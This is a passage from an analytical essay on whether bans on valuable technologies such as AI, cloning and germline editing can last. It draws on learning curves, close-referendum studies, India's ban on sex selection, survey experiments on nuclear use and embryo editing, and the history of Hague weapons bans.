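Suppose the first procedure costs $100,000, the price falls 20% each time the total number of procedures doubles, and patients would pay up to $50,000. After ten doublings, the price would be about $11,000. But if a ban stops doctors after the second procedure, the price stays at $80,000 and nobody wants to buy. Regulation kept nuclear power expensive in a similar way. A ban may also keep the procedure from becoming safer, since doctors learn from complications.

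The table also shows how such a ban could fail. The price drops below $50,000 after only 16 procedures, which a single clinic in a permissive country could perform in a year. Real technologies often need much more production than this before prices fall as far, but the early doublings always take the fewest procedures.

Learning also continues if people want the technology badly enough to use it illegally. According to Sandberg, bans on recreational drugs sharply reduced scientific research on those drugs, while criminals found new ways to make fentanyl and invented drugs the law did not yet cover. A ban can therefore stop a technology from improving if demand is weak at the start, but is much less likely to once demand is strong.

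### When precursors improve anyway

Precursors can improve a banned technology even if nobody uses it, as computing power does in Gan's model of an AI pause. People who discuss such pauses call the untapped potential that builds up an *overhang*. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* gives it as one reason the world might be worse off after a six-month pause than before it.

Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside cause paused progress and developers then caught up rapidly by using better inputs. The closest match was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, and during the war engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get these engines until after 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and within two years speeds had almost caught up with the pre-war trend.

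Heninger concludes that catching up after a ban is uncommon. Investors and students move to other fields during a ban, and they may not come back. If the banned technology accounted for most of the demand for its inputs, those inputs will improve more slowly too. Heninger expects this with AI, which is a major source of demand for the chips it runs on. But racing cars accounted for almost none of the demand for jet engines, so the racing ban did not affect engine makers.

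Germline editing is more like the racing car, because companies that sell somatic treatments will want better editing tools even if using them to make a baby is banned. Heninger also set a stricter test than the critics need, because a ban comes under strain once the technology is good enough to tempt somebody to use it, even if it has not returned to its old trend.

One reader of Heninger's article suggested the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s as another example. These limited battleships while aircraft kept improving, and the United States built a large fleet of aircraft carriers once the treaties had ended. Heninger found some sign of catching up in the American figures but did not trust the data, and another reader replied that the war was reason enough to build the carriers. The case remains unsettled, but engineers did improve an alternative to the weapon that the treaties restricted.

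Even some advocates of a ban on advanced AI expect it to fail eventually. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say they expect that, given enough time, researchers will find much more efficient ways to build AI or some rogue actor will get around the ban. They want the ban to delay advanced AI, and hope that biotechnology will mature in the meantime.

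### Refusing at any price

In the models of temptation, people weigh what they would gain by breaking a rule against what they would lose. Some people don't do this with some rules. A parent who would refuse to sell a child for $10,000 will not reconsider at $20,000, and may be more offended by the higher offer. If everyone in a position to break a ban felt this way about it, the technology could become far more valuable without making anyone more willing to break the ban, and premise 1 would be false for that ban.

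Whether people still support a ban once the technology is safe depends on why they object to it. Someone who opposes germline editing only because it might injure the child would then have no objection, but someone who thinks it wrong to design a person would still object. Many people hold both views, and while the procedure is dangerous they don't need to find out which matters more to them.

A taboo can also restrain people who do not share it. In an example from AI Impacts, if Pfizer had defied medical ethics and deliberately infected volunteers with covid to test its vaccine, it would have lost its standing among doctors and might not have survived. But AI Impacts also notes that governments and companies do things that most people condemn when they think they can keep them secret, and that norms differ between countries. Taboos can also be unstable. After the editor of a major climate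 journal broke the taboo against geoengineering research, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within about two years.

To last for generations, a taboo also has to persuade people who did not live through the events that produced it. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger argues that this matters more than an institution's power to enforce its rules, since even a police state will not last if its own elite stops believing in it. Many people formed their views on cloning in the years after Dolly. Their grandchildren may grow up with embryo testing as a routine part of having a baby, and may find the old objections to cloning harder to understand.

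### Stopping an invention and stopping its spread

Heninger argues in *Muddling Along* that ordinary institutions could maintain a ban on AI for decades, without the global police state that Matthew Barnett thought a lasting ban would plausibly require. Heninger's reason is that "regulation to prevent innovation is much easier than regulation to prevent proliferation". Most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities. It needs capital, educated workers, the rule of law and the prospect of profit, and few places have all of these. When regulation destroys one of these centres, the work typically does not just move to a country with looser rules. Copying is much easier, because the copier has a design to follow and already knows that it works. By Heninger's count, about ten countries have nuclear weapons, but only the United States and France developed them independently.

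Politicians are also less tempted by a technology that does not exist yet. They hear large promises about many new technologies and cannot easily tell which will come true. They may therefore feel very little pressure to lift a ban on a technology before it becomes useful, even if it will one day be worth trillions.

Heninger admits that AI may be harder to stop than other technologies, because researchers can work remotely and anyone with a copy of a finished system can send it abroad. Sandberg's survey of past bans supports this concern, finding that bans tend to fail when people can develop a technology in small, cheap settings that are hard to monitor. Heninger answers that the most capable AI systems need specialised chips that very few companies can make.

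Barnett and colleagues would object that the technologies in Heninger's examples had good substitutes or offered no decisive advantage. Drago replies that this position is unfalsifiable, because it treats any technology that people chose not to develop as unimportant. His criticism is fair when critics judge a technology's value by what became of it, but they could avoid it by estimating the value first. Some of them rely on a claim that is even harder to refute. Sandberg discusses Nick Bostrom's *technology completion conjecture*, which holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide. The conjecture sets no deadline, so even a ban that lasted a century would not disprove it, and most of Heninger's evidence comes from pauses of about fifty years.

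If Heninger is right, bans on cloning and germline editing may still become harder to keep. Biologists have known how to clone a mammal since Dolly, and the Chinese researcher He Jiankui edited human embryos that became children before the authorities arrested him. But nobody has yet made either procedure safe and reliable in people. If a clinic does, every other country with a ban will have to stop people from copying a procedure whose benefits they can see, which Heninger considers much harder.

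## Evidence from close referendums and from India's ban on sex selection

Laws often outlive the majorities that passed them, partly because so many people have to agree to a repeal. In an economics dissertation at Stanford University, Zach Freitas-Groff measured how long the effect of passing a law lasts. The Stanford IRiSS page *Zach Freitas-Groff* describes the question as whether policies follow voters' changing views or can stay stuck for long periods.

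### Proposals that barely passed and barely failed

Freitas-Groff looked only at American state referendums that finished within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, which is usually 50%. Popular proposals are more likely both to pass and to survive, so in a comparison of all referendums, a proposal's survival might be due mostly to its popularity rather than to the vote. But a proposal with 50.3% of the vote has almost the same support as one with 49.7%, and rain on polling day could have reversed either result. If narrow winners are much more often in force forty years later than narrow losers, the vote itself is the most likely reason.

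Economists call this method *regression discontinuity*. The researcher fits a trend to the cases on each side of the threshold and measures the gap between the two trends at the threshold. The method fails if somebody can control which side a case falls on. Researchers have worried about this in recent US House elections, where the incumbent's party wins more of the very close races than chance would predict, but they found no such pattern in other American elections or in nine other countries.

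Freitas-Groff traced more than 800 state policies that had gone to close referendums since 1900. According to the paper's abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* reprinted in November 2023, passing raised the chance that a policy was in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. Many of the policies that narrowly failed became law within a few years or decades, but few did after that. A century after the vote, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed.

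These laws do not appear to last just because they are too trivial for anyone to repeal. Freitas-Groff rated each policy's impact on a five-point scale and collected official forecasts of its effect on public finances, and neither measure predicted how long the effect of the vote lasted. Excluding laws that had arguably become obsolete made the effect larger, because legislators often repeal such laws.

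The pattern was similar for laws in Congress and for referendums outside the United States, although these samples were smaller and covered shorter periods. In Congress, a proposal that failed often passed later in a weaker form. Something similar happened with taxes, which suggests that a vote matters less in the long run when the two sides can settle on a figure in between. Legislators can similarly soften many technology bans by adding exceptions.

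Loss of interest best explained the data. Proposals tend to reach the ballot when unusually many people care about them. Interest then returns to normal, and few politicians or campaigners try to reopen the question. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that voters come to like a policy after living with it, or that policies create their own supporters.

If this is right, a ban can stay in force for a century mainly because nobody is thinking about it. That helps people who want a ban to last, but it also means that a ban's age is weak evidence of how many people would defend it against a serious attempt at repeal.

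### When more people have a reason to care

Apart from the attention a policy received, very little predicted whether it would last. The effect of a vote faded faster when the policy directly affected more people, and when the subject had received more news coverage before the election campaign. Freitas-Groff describes the difference as modest.

When a banned technology becomes useful, more people have a personal stake in the ban and the press covers it more. Almost nobody today is worse off because of a ban on cloning, and newspapers seldom mention it. If a banned procedure could prevent a common disease, the ban would affect millions of people and journalists would write about them. The ban would then be less like the typical policy in this study and more like the ones whose effects faded sooner.

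This does not show that attention leads to repeal, however. Freitas-Groff measured the gap between narrow winners and narrow losers, which can shrink in two ways. Suppose that it falls from 40 points to 20. The share of winners still in force could be 60% instead of 80%, because more were repealed. Or the share of losers that have since become law could be 60% instead of 40%, with no extra repeals. Only the first would suggest that bans are less likely to last. Freitas-Groff also compared policies that attracted different amounts of attention from the start, whereas a technology that becomes useful brings new attention to an existing ban.

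Other limits matter more. Few of the 800 policies banned a technology, and Freitas-Groff did not track what the forbidden things were worth, so the study cannot show what happens to a ban when that value rises. The referendums were also close, so the results may not apply to a ban with overwhelming support, which a ban on cloning people may have. *Structural Extrapolation in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) gives an example of this problem from local votes on school spending. Narrow approvals raised house prices, but the effect may be different in districts that voted decisively either way, because residents there have different preferences from those in closely divided districts.

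Freitas-Groff addressed this with a simulation in a later version of the paper. For proposals with more than 55% support, the effect of passing was about a quarter smaller after a century, because a popular proposal that fails will probably pass at a later attempt. The vote that created a popular ban therefore made less difference, but this doesn't mean the ban is more fragile.

The study also records only whether a law was in force, so a ban that everyone ignored would count as a success for as long as it stayed in force. To learn whether people obey a ban on something they want, we have to look at their behaviour, and India's ban on sex selection is an unusually well-studied example.

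### A ban on something people already wanted

Many Indian families strongly prefer sons. India legalised abortion on certain grounds in 1971, and clinics soon began to offer tests that revealed the sex of a fetus. Doctors had introduced amniocentesis, which samples the fluid around the fetus, to look for abnormalities, but both it and ultrasound also show the sex. Nandi and Deolalikar (2013), in *Does a Legal Ban on Sex-Selective Abortions Improve Child Sex Ratios?*, report that the tests were cheap and that portable equipment made them available in villages without basic health facilities.

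The Indian government banned fetal sex tests in public hospitals in 1978. After a public campaign, the state of Maharashtra extended the ban to private clinics in 1988. Parliament passed a national law in 1994, which took effect in 1996. A first offence could bring three years in prison and a fine of 10,000 rupees. Doctors could still use the same equipment for other purposes, so finding an ultrasound machine in a clinic did not show that the clinic had broken the law.

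The temptation to break the law also grew, for reasons unrelated to it. Tests became cheaper during the 1980s and 1990s, and couples wanted fewer children. If boys and girls are equally likely, a couple with five children has a 3% chance of having no son, while a couple who stop at two have a 25% chance, so they have much more reason to pay for a test.

Indians broke the law on a very large scale. Rastogi and Sharma (2022), in *Unwanted daughters*, cite an estimate that parents aborted as many as 480,000 girls a year between 1995 and 2005, nearly all of that period after the law took effect. Other researchers have put the annual figure at between 50,000 and 100,000. The census also suggests that sex selection was widespread. India had 945 girls under seven for every 1,000 boys in 1991, 927 in 2001 and 914 in 2011, while the natural figure is usually between 950 and 970. In 2011 the country's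 home secretary said that nothing the government had tried in forty years had made any difference.

### What would have happened without the ban

The home secretary's conclusion does not follow from the census, because the number of girls might have fallen further without the law. Nandi and Deolalikar tested this by comparing Maharashtra with its neighbouring states. Maharashtra already had a ban, so the national law changed little there, but it was new to the neighbours. If the law worked, the neighbours should have done better than Maharashtra between the 1991 and 2001 censuses. This is a *difference-in-differences* comparison, which subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other.

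The table gives the number of girls per 1,000 boys in districts on both sides of the state border, leaving out the villages closest to it.

| Villages | 1991 | 2001 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maharashtra (ban since 1988) | 965 | 939 | −27 |
| Neighbouring states (ban from 1996) | 989 | 982 | −7 |

The number of girls per 1,000 boys fell in both groups, but by about 20 less where the ban was new. Adjusting for literacy, caste, health services and other differences between the villages barely changed this figure, which was only weakly significant. Other rural samples, including one of more than half a million villages across India, gave effects of 14 to 26 girls per 1,000 boys, with stronger statistical support. Nandi and Deolalikar calculate that at least 106,000 more girls were alive in the newly covered rural areas because of the law.

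The villages right beside the border showed no clear effect. Before 1996, a couple in Maharashtra could avoid the state's ban by visiting a clinic a few miles away in the next state. The national law closed that route, so it may have helped girls on both sides of the border. If so, comparing the two sides would miss much of the benefit. A sample of 1,447 towns showed a significant gain of 14 girls per 1,000 boys. Three smaller samples gave larger estimates, of 17 to 20, but included too few towns to rule out chance.

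The comparison's weak point is its reliance on Maharashtra. It assumes that without the national law, the number of girls would have changed by the same amount there as elsewhere, and Nandi and Deolalikar admit that their evidence for this is "not fully conclusive". If clinics spread faster in Maharashtra than in its neighbours, or if the state's own ban was wearing off in the 1990s, the number of girls there would have fallen relative to other states for reasons unrelated to the national law. The method would then overstate the national law's effect.

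Rastogi and Sharma dealt with much of this problem by adding a second comparison state, Jammu and Kashmir, which had no ban until 2002. Their results were similar with either state, which is hard to explain by anything peculiar to Maharashtra. They also compared families within each state. Parents rarely select the sex of their first child, so its sex is close to random, but those who have a girl first are much more likely to select later. If the ban worked, it should have changed later births in these families and had little effect on families that already had a son.

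Their data support this. After the national ban, the chance that a later child was a girl rose by 2.5 percentage points in families with a firstborn girl, relative to families with a firstborn boy. But only 1.5 points of that came from a rise in the families with a firstborn girl. The other point came from a fall in the families with a firstborn boy, which could be chance. Across all second and later births, the share of girls rose by only 0.3 points, which is too little to distinguish from no change. That would be roughly 11 more girls per 1,000 boys, a little below Nandi and Deolalikar's range. The ban probably prevented some sex selection, but how much is uncertain.

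### Who obeyed, and what they did instead

The change in births came mostly from the poorer 60% of households. Rastogi and Sharma argue that richer couples could pay an underground clinic or travel, and poorer couples could not. They inferred this from the pattern of births and did not observe the clinics, but it fits the theory of lawbreaking. A ban raises the price of the forbidden thing, and the people who stop buying it are those who cannot afford the new price, even if they want it as much as anyone else. The law had the least effect on wealthier families, who were more inclined to break it, since sex selection had been more common among them before the ban.

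The law did nothing to reduce the preference for sons, and families found other ways to act on it. Relative to boys, girls born in the newly covered states after the ban were 2.3 percentage points less likely to finish the tenth grade and 3.5 points less likely to finish the twelfth. Girls' attainment did not fall, but boys' rose, apparently because parents concentrated their money on sons. The International Economic Association's *Banning sex-selective abortion has unintended effects on the health and education* reports that families whose first child was a girl also kept having children until they had a boy.

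Dasgupta and Sharma conclude that programmes aimed at social norms reduce the harm that comes from restricting supply alone. But such programmes don't always succeed. According to CEDA's *The perils of tackling skewed sex ratios*, early results from India's fifth National Family Health Survey showed that the number of girls per 1,000 boys had fallen in several states, despite a national campaign to value daughters.

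So India's ban failed because people evaded it, though it probably still changed who was born. This counts against the critics' strongest claim, that a ban on something people badly want achieves nothing. But the effect was modest, which offers little reassurance to anyone who needs a ban to prevent every use of a technology.

India also shows no sign of repealing the ban. As evidence of evasion mounted, the government widened the law in 2003 and later stepped up enforcement. Evasion may have protected the law, because couples who could pay a clinic for sex selection despite the ban had no need to campaign for its repeal.

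## Survey experiments on whether people keep a taboo when breaking it pays

Indian couples had growing reason to break the ban on prenatal sex tests, but prices, family size and policing all changed in the same years, so nobody can say how much each increase in temptation mattered. A survey experiment can isolate the effect of temptation. Researchers write versions of a story that differ only in what someone would gain by breaking a taboo, give each respondent one version at random, and compare the answers. The drawback is that the respondents' choices have no real consequences.

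Most of these experiments are about nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers have never accepted a general ban on using them, yet no state has used one in war since 1945, and many scholars attribute this to a taboo.

### A terrorist laboratory

In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in a laboratory in Syria. The United States could attack the laboratory with nuclear or conventional weapons, and about the same number of civilians would die either way. The nuclear strike always had a 90% chance of success. The conventional strike had a 90%, 70% or 45% chance, depending on the version the respondent read.

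When the nuclear and conventional strikes were equally likely to succeed, roughly one respondent in five preferred the nuclear one. That share rose to about two in five when the conventional strike had a 70% chance of success, and to about half when it had a 45% chance.

Roughly four in five respondents chose the conventional strike in the first version. Indifferent respondents would have split about evenly, so most had some aversion to nuclear weapons. But for many of them, that aversion did not outweigh a large difference in effectiveness. Press and colleagues concluded that the public does not regard nuclear use as "unthinkable", and that its attitudes depend largely on military usefulness.

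The stakes in this story were extreme, since a failed strike might leave terrorists with a nuclear bomb. Someone who would break a taboo to prevent that might still keep it when the gain was large but less extreme.

### A war with Iran

Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, based their next experiment on the choice President Truman faced in 1945. In the scenario, Iran attacks the United States, which can either continue a ground war that will kill 20,000 of its soldiers or end the war by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. Sagan told a Harvard audience that 60% of respondents supported the bombing when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and almost 60% when it would kill two million (The Harvard Crimson, 2017).

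These versions changed the harm and kept the benefit constant. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes an experiment that also changed the benefit. In 2024 the researchers surveyed 2,957 paid volunteers, split almost equally between Democrats and Republicans. Everyone read about much the same war, with a forecast of 100, 1,000, 8,000, 20,000 or 40,000 American deaths, or no forecast. In these versions, a nuclear strike would prevent all further American deaths and kill either 100,000 or two million Iranian civilians.

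Support for the smaller strike rose from 13.8% when the story gave no forecast to 50% when it forecast 40,000 American deaths. Support for the larger strike rose from 14.8% to 35.9%.

A larger benefit therefore weakened the taboo, as premise 1 implies, but not in proportion. More than 20% of respondents would use the bomb to save 100 soldiers, and only about twice that share would use it to save 40,000. Support also differed between two cases in which the bomb would save 8,000 soldiers. Fewer respondents would use it to reduce American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000 than from 8,000 to zero.

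People varied widely in how much it took to persuade them. The researchers measured each person's *punitiveness* with questions on eight issues, such as the death penalty, abortion and whether some people deserve to suffer. More than 40% of the most punitive group, about a third of the sample, would use the bomb to save 100 soldiers, while only 29% of the least punitive would use it to save 40,000, even if offered the smaller strike. These answers follow a pattern similar to that of the thousand imaginary clinics, though that model was crude.

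The choice of alternatives mattered too. Later in the survey, everyone could choose either strike or the ground war. Among people who had first considered only the larger strike, 27.6% had chosen it, but 40% now chose one of the two strikes. Among those who had first considered only the smaller strike, the share choosing a strike went from 31.6% to 32.2%. Both groups now had the same three options, so the difference of about eight points probably came from what they had seen first. Killing 100,000 people seemed more acceptable after people had thought about killing two million. One respondent called it "kind of like a bargain". Campaigners for an exception to a ban might benefit from the same effect if the public has spent years imagining something much worse.

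About 70% of all choices in this experiment were for the ground war. Even with 40,000 American lives at stake, support for a nuclear strike was lower than the 60% Sagan reported with 20,000 at stake. The samples differed, and the questions may have measured different things, because people sometimes support a decision they would not have made themselves.

Hatred of the enemy may explain some of the support. A commentary in War on the Rocks suggested that deep hatred of Iran explained the 2017 results, and the link with punitiveness makes this more plausible. But hatred cannot explain why support rose with the number of soldiers saved, since all participants read about the same enemy.

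Some people in India, as well as in the United States, are willing to support the use of nuclear weapons. An article in Lawfare describes experiments in both countries that varied which country dropped the bomb. Between 37% and 54% of respondents supported nuclear use, and they were no less supportive when a foreign ally or partner dropped the bomb than when their own country did. But none of the targets had nuclear weapons, so respondents did not have to consider nuclear retaliation.

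### No taboo, or a taboo with a price

Some researchers conclude from these results that there is no nuclear taboo. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* treats rising support for nuclear use as evidence against one. On this view, people would refuse to break a taboo whatever the benefit, so a rule they abandon when enough soldiers are at risk is only a preference.

Other researchers use "taboo" more loosely. According to *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, published by CISAC, the Stanford centre that Sagan co-directs, the recent survey research examines how strong the taboo is and what weakens it, without rejecting the idea that one exists. When a conventional strike worked equally well, four in five people preferred it, so something restrained them from choosing the nuclear one.

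The experiments cannot settle how many people would refuse a strike however many American deaths were forecast. Each person saw only one forecast, and half of those who saw the highest still refused the smaller strike. Some of them might have agreed if the forecast had been 400,000 deaths, while others might never have agreed. But many people do agree when the forecast is high enough, and that is sufficient for the critics' argument. A ban that depends on such people will weaken as what it forbids becomes more useful, whether or not we call their reluctance a taboo.

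In *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments*, Sagan and Valentino (2025) looked for arguments that would reduce support for a nuclear strike. They showed people arguments for and against a strike together, as in a public debate. Most arguments had little effect once respondents had also read the reply. The exception was the warning that an American strike would set a precedent and encourage other countries to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. This warning reduced support even after a counterargument, while moral and legal arguments reduced it much less.

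The result is encouraging for anyone who wants the restraint to last, but fear of setting a precedent is closer to a state's reason for keeping a treaty in the repeated prisoner's dilemma than to a taboo. That reason may be strong for weapons but weak for medicine, because a couple who edit an embryo have no cause to fear that another couple will do the same to them.

Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery found a stronger norm in 2020, when they repeated the part of the Iran survey about bombing a city with conventional weapons and added questions about the laws of war. Their respondents strongly believed that targeting civilians is wrong, and the researchers thought a majority would probably oppose such an attack in real life. Because the attack was conventional, the result is more relevant to the norm against killing civilians than to the norm against nuclear weapons.

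Respondents may object to nuclear weapons as such or to the slaughter they usually cause, and technology may soon make it possible to have the weapons without the slaughter. A small, accurate nuclear weapon that killed few civilians would remove the second objection but not the first. Similarly, safe embryo editing would remove the objection that it is dangerous but not the objection to designing a child. In *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse* (2025), the political scientists Colleen Larkin and Stacie Goddard discuss why advanced precision weapons require a new understanding of nuclear restraint. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, an article in *International Organization*, calls the survey evidence impressive but contested, and argues that weaknesses in the underlying theory make the evidence a poor guide to the future.

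### Testing or editing embryos for a better chance at college

Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023) asked Americans whether they would use genetic technology to help a child get into a good college. In January 2022 they surveyed 6,823 people and asked each about one of three services, chosen at random: embryo testing that adds up the small effects of many DNA variants, embryo editing, or a course to prepare for the SAT, an American college admissions test.

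Each of the three services would raise the child's chance of attending one of the top 100 colleges from 3% to 5%. Respondents had to assume that the service was free. Those asked about testing or editing also had to assume that it was safe and that they were already using IVF. The researchers told half the people in each group that one in ten people in their position used the service, and the other half that nine in ten did.

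| Service | No moral objection | Average stated likelihood of using it | Share more than 50% likely to use it | Increase in likelihood if 9 in 10 others use it, not 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo editing | 41% | 34% | 28% | 4 points |
| Embryo testing | 58% | 43% | 38% | 5 points |
| SAT course | 76% | 69% | 68% | 4 points |

Because the benefit was the same, the difference between 69% and 34% roughly measures how much people dislike the idea of editing an embryo, or distrust it despite the assurance of safety. This reluctance is considerable, but more than a quarter of respondents said they would probably edit an embryo for a gain of two percentage points, which suggests that many people would not need a large benefit. Meyer and colleagues admit that they cannot tell whether respondents considered two points small. They also did not vary the benefit, so their results do not show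 how many more people would choose editing for a gain of, say, ten points.

Respondents under 35 gave an average likelihood of 41% that they would use editing, compared with 34% in the whole sample, although their moral views were about the same. One likely reason is that they are the ones who might have a baby. If so, their personal stake made them more willing to use editing without making them approve of it more.

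Hearing that nearly everybody else used a service had a small effect, so it gives little support for a slide as steep as the one in the clinics example. But reading a sentence in a questionnaire is a weak substitute for seeing friends with healthy edited children. IVF became acceptable quickly once people could see that it worked. Meyer and colleagues note that most Americans objected to it in a 1969 poll, but more than 60% supported it in 1978, a month after the first IVF baby was born. The polls were nine years apart, so the birth may not account for the whole change. In Meyer and colleagues' own survey, only 6% called IVF morally wrong.

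### Curing disease and improving children

Meyer and colleagues asked a single moral question about medical and nonmedical uses together, so their results can't show whether people judge the two differently, which is the division that matters most for the future of a ban. The Pew Research Center asked Americans about these uses separately in 2018. It found that 72% thought it appropriate to change a baby's genes to treat a serious disease the baby would have at birth, 60% to reduce the risk of a serious disease later in life, and 19% to make the baby more intelligent.

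Opinion on embryo testing divides in the same way. Harvard Medical School's *Study Reveals Mixed Public Opinion on Polygenic Embryo Screening for IVF* reports that nearly three-quarters of American adults supported testing embryos for the risk of certain health conditions, but only about a third approved of testing to predict traits unrelated to disease. Nearly all respondents worried about some possible harm to individuals or society.

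Meyer and colleagues describe acceptance of editing as much higher in their survey, where 41% had no moral objection, than in a 2016 survey of 185 countries, where 18% agreed with editing for intelligence. The comparison is weak because their figure comes from one country and from a question that mentioned medical uses.

If these opinions became law, the ban would probably gain an exception for serious disease rather than be repealed. That exception might then widen, since a majority in Pew's survey already accepted editing to reduce a lifetime risk.

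### From answers to decisions

Surveys may overestimate how many people would actually use these technologies. Awad, Colombatto and colleagues warn in *Public perceptions of polygenic testing and embryo selection for non-medical traits* that parents may choose differently once they have test results than they said they would in a survey. Few people in Meyer's sample would have been using IVF, which is expensive and physically demanding, and UCLA Anderson Review notes that respondents might lose interest if they knew more about the technology. On the other hand, Meyer and colleagues deliberately asked about a controversial use, and more people might want to edit an embryo to spare a child a serious illness.

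People who want to use a technology may also not want to legalise it. Meyer and colleagues point out that someone might prefer a more equal society and still choose a service that gives their own child an advantage. Such a person could vote to keep a ban on gene editing but use it if the ban ended. The survey also did not ask anyone to break a law, so it measured part of what people would gain from editing but not how much the risk of punishment would deter them.

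Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the scenarios in survey experiments on nuclear weapons are fictitious and "stripped of real political stakes". They ran their own experiment before the 2016 presidential election, using Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons. Who is president could matter a great deal. During the war with Iran in 2026, AP-NORC's *Most say the United States' recent military actions against Iran have gone too far* found that only 27% of Americans had much trust in Trump's ability to make the right decisions about nuclear weapons.

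The same poll found that 62% opposed sending ground troops to Iran. In the survey experiments, a ground war was already under way and respondents had to choose between continuing it and dropping the bomb, but in the real war many Americans wanted neither. The hypothetical war also began with an Iranian attack, which might have rallied the public. CISSM's *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (2026), a University of Maryland review, found no such rally in polls from the first two months of the real war.

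The people who make the decision may also be more cautious than the public. Reid Pauly studied records of war games that American officials and other experts played during the Cold War, and reported in 2018 that the players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. An American president decides whether to order a nuclear strike, so a majority willing to use the bomb has no effect unless the president agrees. Embryo editing needs far less agreement, because 5% of parents could keep a clinic in business even if the other 95% refused it at any price.

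## The record of weapons bans

Weapons bans come closer than surveys to a proper test of premise 1. Survey respondents risk nothing by keeping a taboo, but a government that has banned a weapon may have to fight without it. Wars and inventions can also make a weapon more valuable for reasons unrelated to the ban.

### Bombs from balloons

In 1899 delegates from 26 countries met in The Hague for a peace conference that Tsar Nicholas II of Russia had proposed. The Russian programme included a ban on dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons. Hull's *The Two Hague Conferences and Their Contributions to International Law* (1908) describes the debate from the official minutes. A subcommittee voted almost unanimously for a permanent ban, and the American delegate, Captain William Crozier, voted with the majority. A week later Crozier asked the conference to limit the ban to five years.

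Crozier argued that it made sense to forbid the balloons of the day as weapons, because nobody could steer them and they carried so little that their explosives would fall "like useless hailstones" on soldiers and civilians alike. But he thought an inventor might one day build a balloon that could strike at the critical point of a battle and decide the outcome while sparing people elsewhere, and a permanent ban would rule this out before anyone knew whether it was possible. He preferred a five-year ban, which governments could extend if balloons still had the same faults. The French and British delegates agreed, a Russian proposal for ten years failed, and the conference adopted the five-year ban unanimously.

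Crozier called this a humanitarian argument, and he may have been sincere, but the delegates agreed to ban the weapon for about as long as they expected it to be useless.

The ban expired in September 1905. At the second Hague conference, in 1907, Belgium proposed renewing it. By then France had a steerable airship, *La Patrie*, which had manoeuvred at a military review and flown the French prime minister around Paris for two hours. The conference voted by 29 to 8 to ban bombing from the air until the end of a third peace conference. France, Germany and Russia voted against. Japan abstained, and its delegates explained that they saw little use in binding themselves towards some powers when the others would still oblige them to keep studying air warfare.

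According to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons*, Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify the new declaration, and progress in flying made the others reluctant. The declaration is formally still in force because the third conference never met. Hull predicted in 1908 that governments would probably accept the airship as a weapon if it proved efficient.

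States began bombing from the air before it had proved efficient. As Scharre and Lamberth recount in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a German zeppelin bombed Liège a month after the First World War began, killing nine civilians. Germany's 78 later air raids on Britain killed about 1,400 people and achieved little militarily.

A permanent ban might not have done any better. The 1907 conference also prohibited attacks on undefended towns "by whatever means", which covered aircraft, and this rule had no end date. In 1939 Germany bombed Warsaw and argued that the rule did not apply because the city was defended. Britain and Germany avoided bombing each other's cities at first because each feared reprisals. On the night of 24 August 1940, several German bombers lost their way and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Germany began the Blitz.

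Scharre and Lamberth attribute this collapse to accident, miscalculation and anger, and note that bombing cities did not break civilian morale in either country. This fits poorly with premise 1, because restraint failed even though bombing cities turned out to be of little use. But air commanders had expected it to achieve far more. The head of the Royal Air Force had claimed, apparently without evidence, that bombing did twenty times as much damage to morale as to property.

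### Poison gas

The 1899 conference also banned projectiles designed to spread asphyxiating gas. No army had a working shell of this kind. Captain Alfred Mahan, the American naval delegate, voted against the ban. Much like Crozier, he argued that nobody could know whether such shells would be decisive, or crueller than other weapons, until somebody had tested them. He also thought it illogical to forbid choking men with gas when a navy could blow a hole in a ship at midnight and drown four or five hundred. Every delegation signed except the American and the British.

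This ban had no end date and was in force when war broke out in 1914. Germany fired shells filled with a chemical irritant at British troops that October, and 18,000 tear gas shells at Russian troops in January 1915, with no effect either time. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand and let the wind carry it towards the enemy. The cloud killed or injured 6,000 French troops. When Britain and France protested, Germany replied that the declaration covered only gas in projectiles. Britain released chlorine a few months later, and before long both sides were firing gas shells in open violation of the declaration.

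Gas turned out to be a poor weapon. Scharre and Lamberth put the deaths from it at about 90,000, less than 1% of the war's total, and it did not end the stalemate in the trenches. But commanders did not know this in the spring of 1915. They were desperate for anything that might work, and the ban failed because they hoped gas would bring a large gain.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons. By then governments knew roughly what they were giving up, and many declared that they would no longer be bound by it if an enemy used gas first. All the major powers had chemical weapons during the Second World War, but they hardly used them in battle. The main exception was Japan, which used gas against China, which had none.

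The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also banned making and storing the weapons, and it provided for inspections. By 2022 governments had destroyed 99% of the stocks they had declared. The Syrian government used gas both before and after it joined the convention.

### Submarines against merchant ships

Governments already knew how valuable submarines were when they restricted them in the 1930s. The 1899 Hague conference had rejected a Russian proposal to ban submarines, at a time when most delegates thought they would be useful only for defending coasts. In the First World War, German submarines sank merchant ships on a scale that threatened Britain's supplies.

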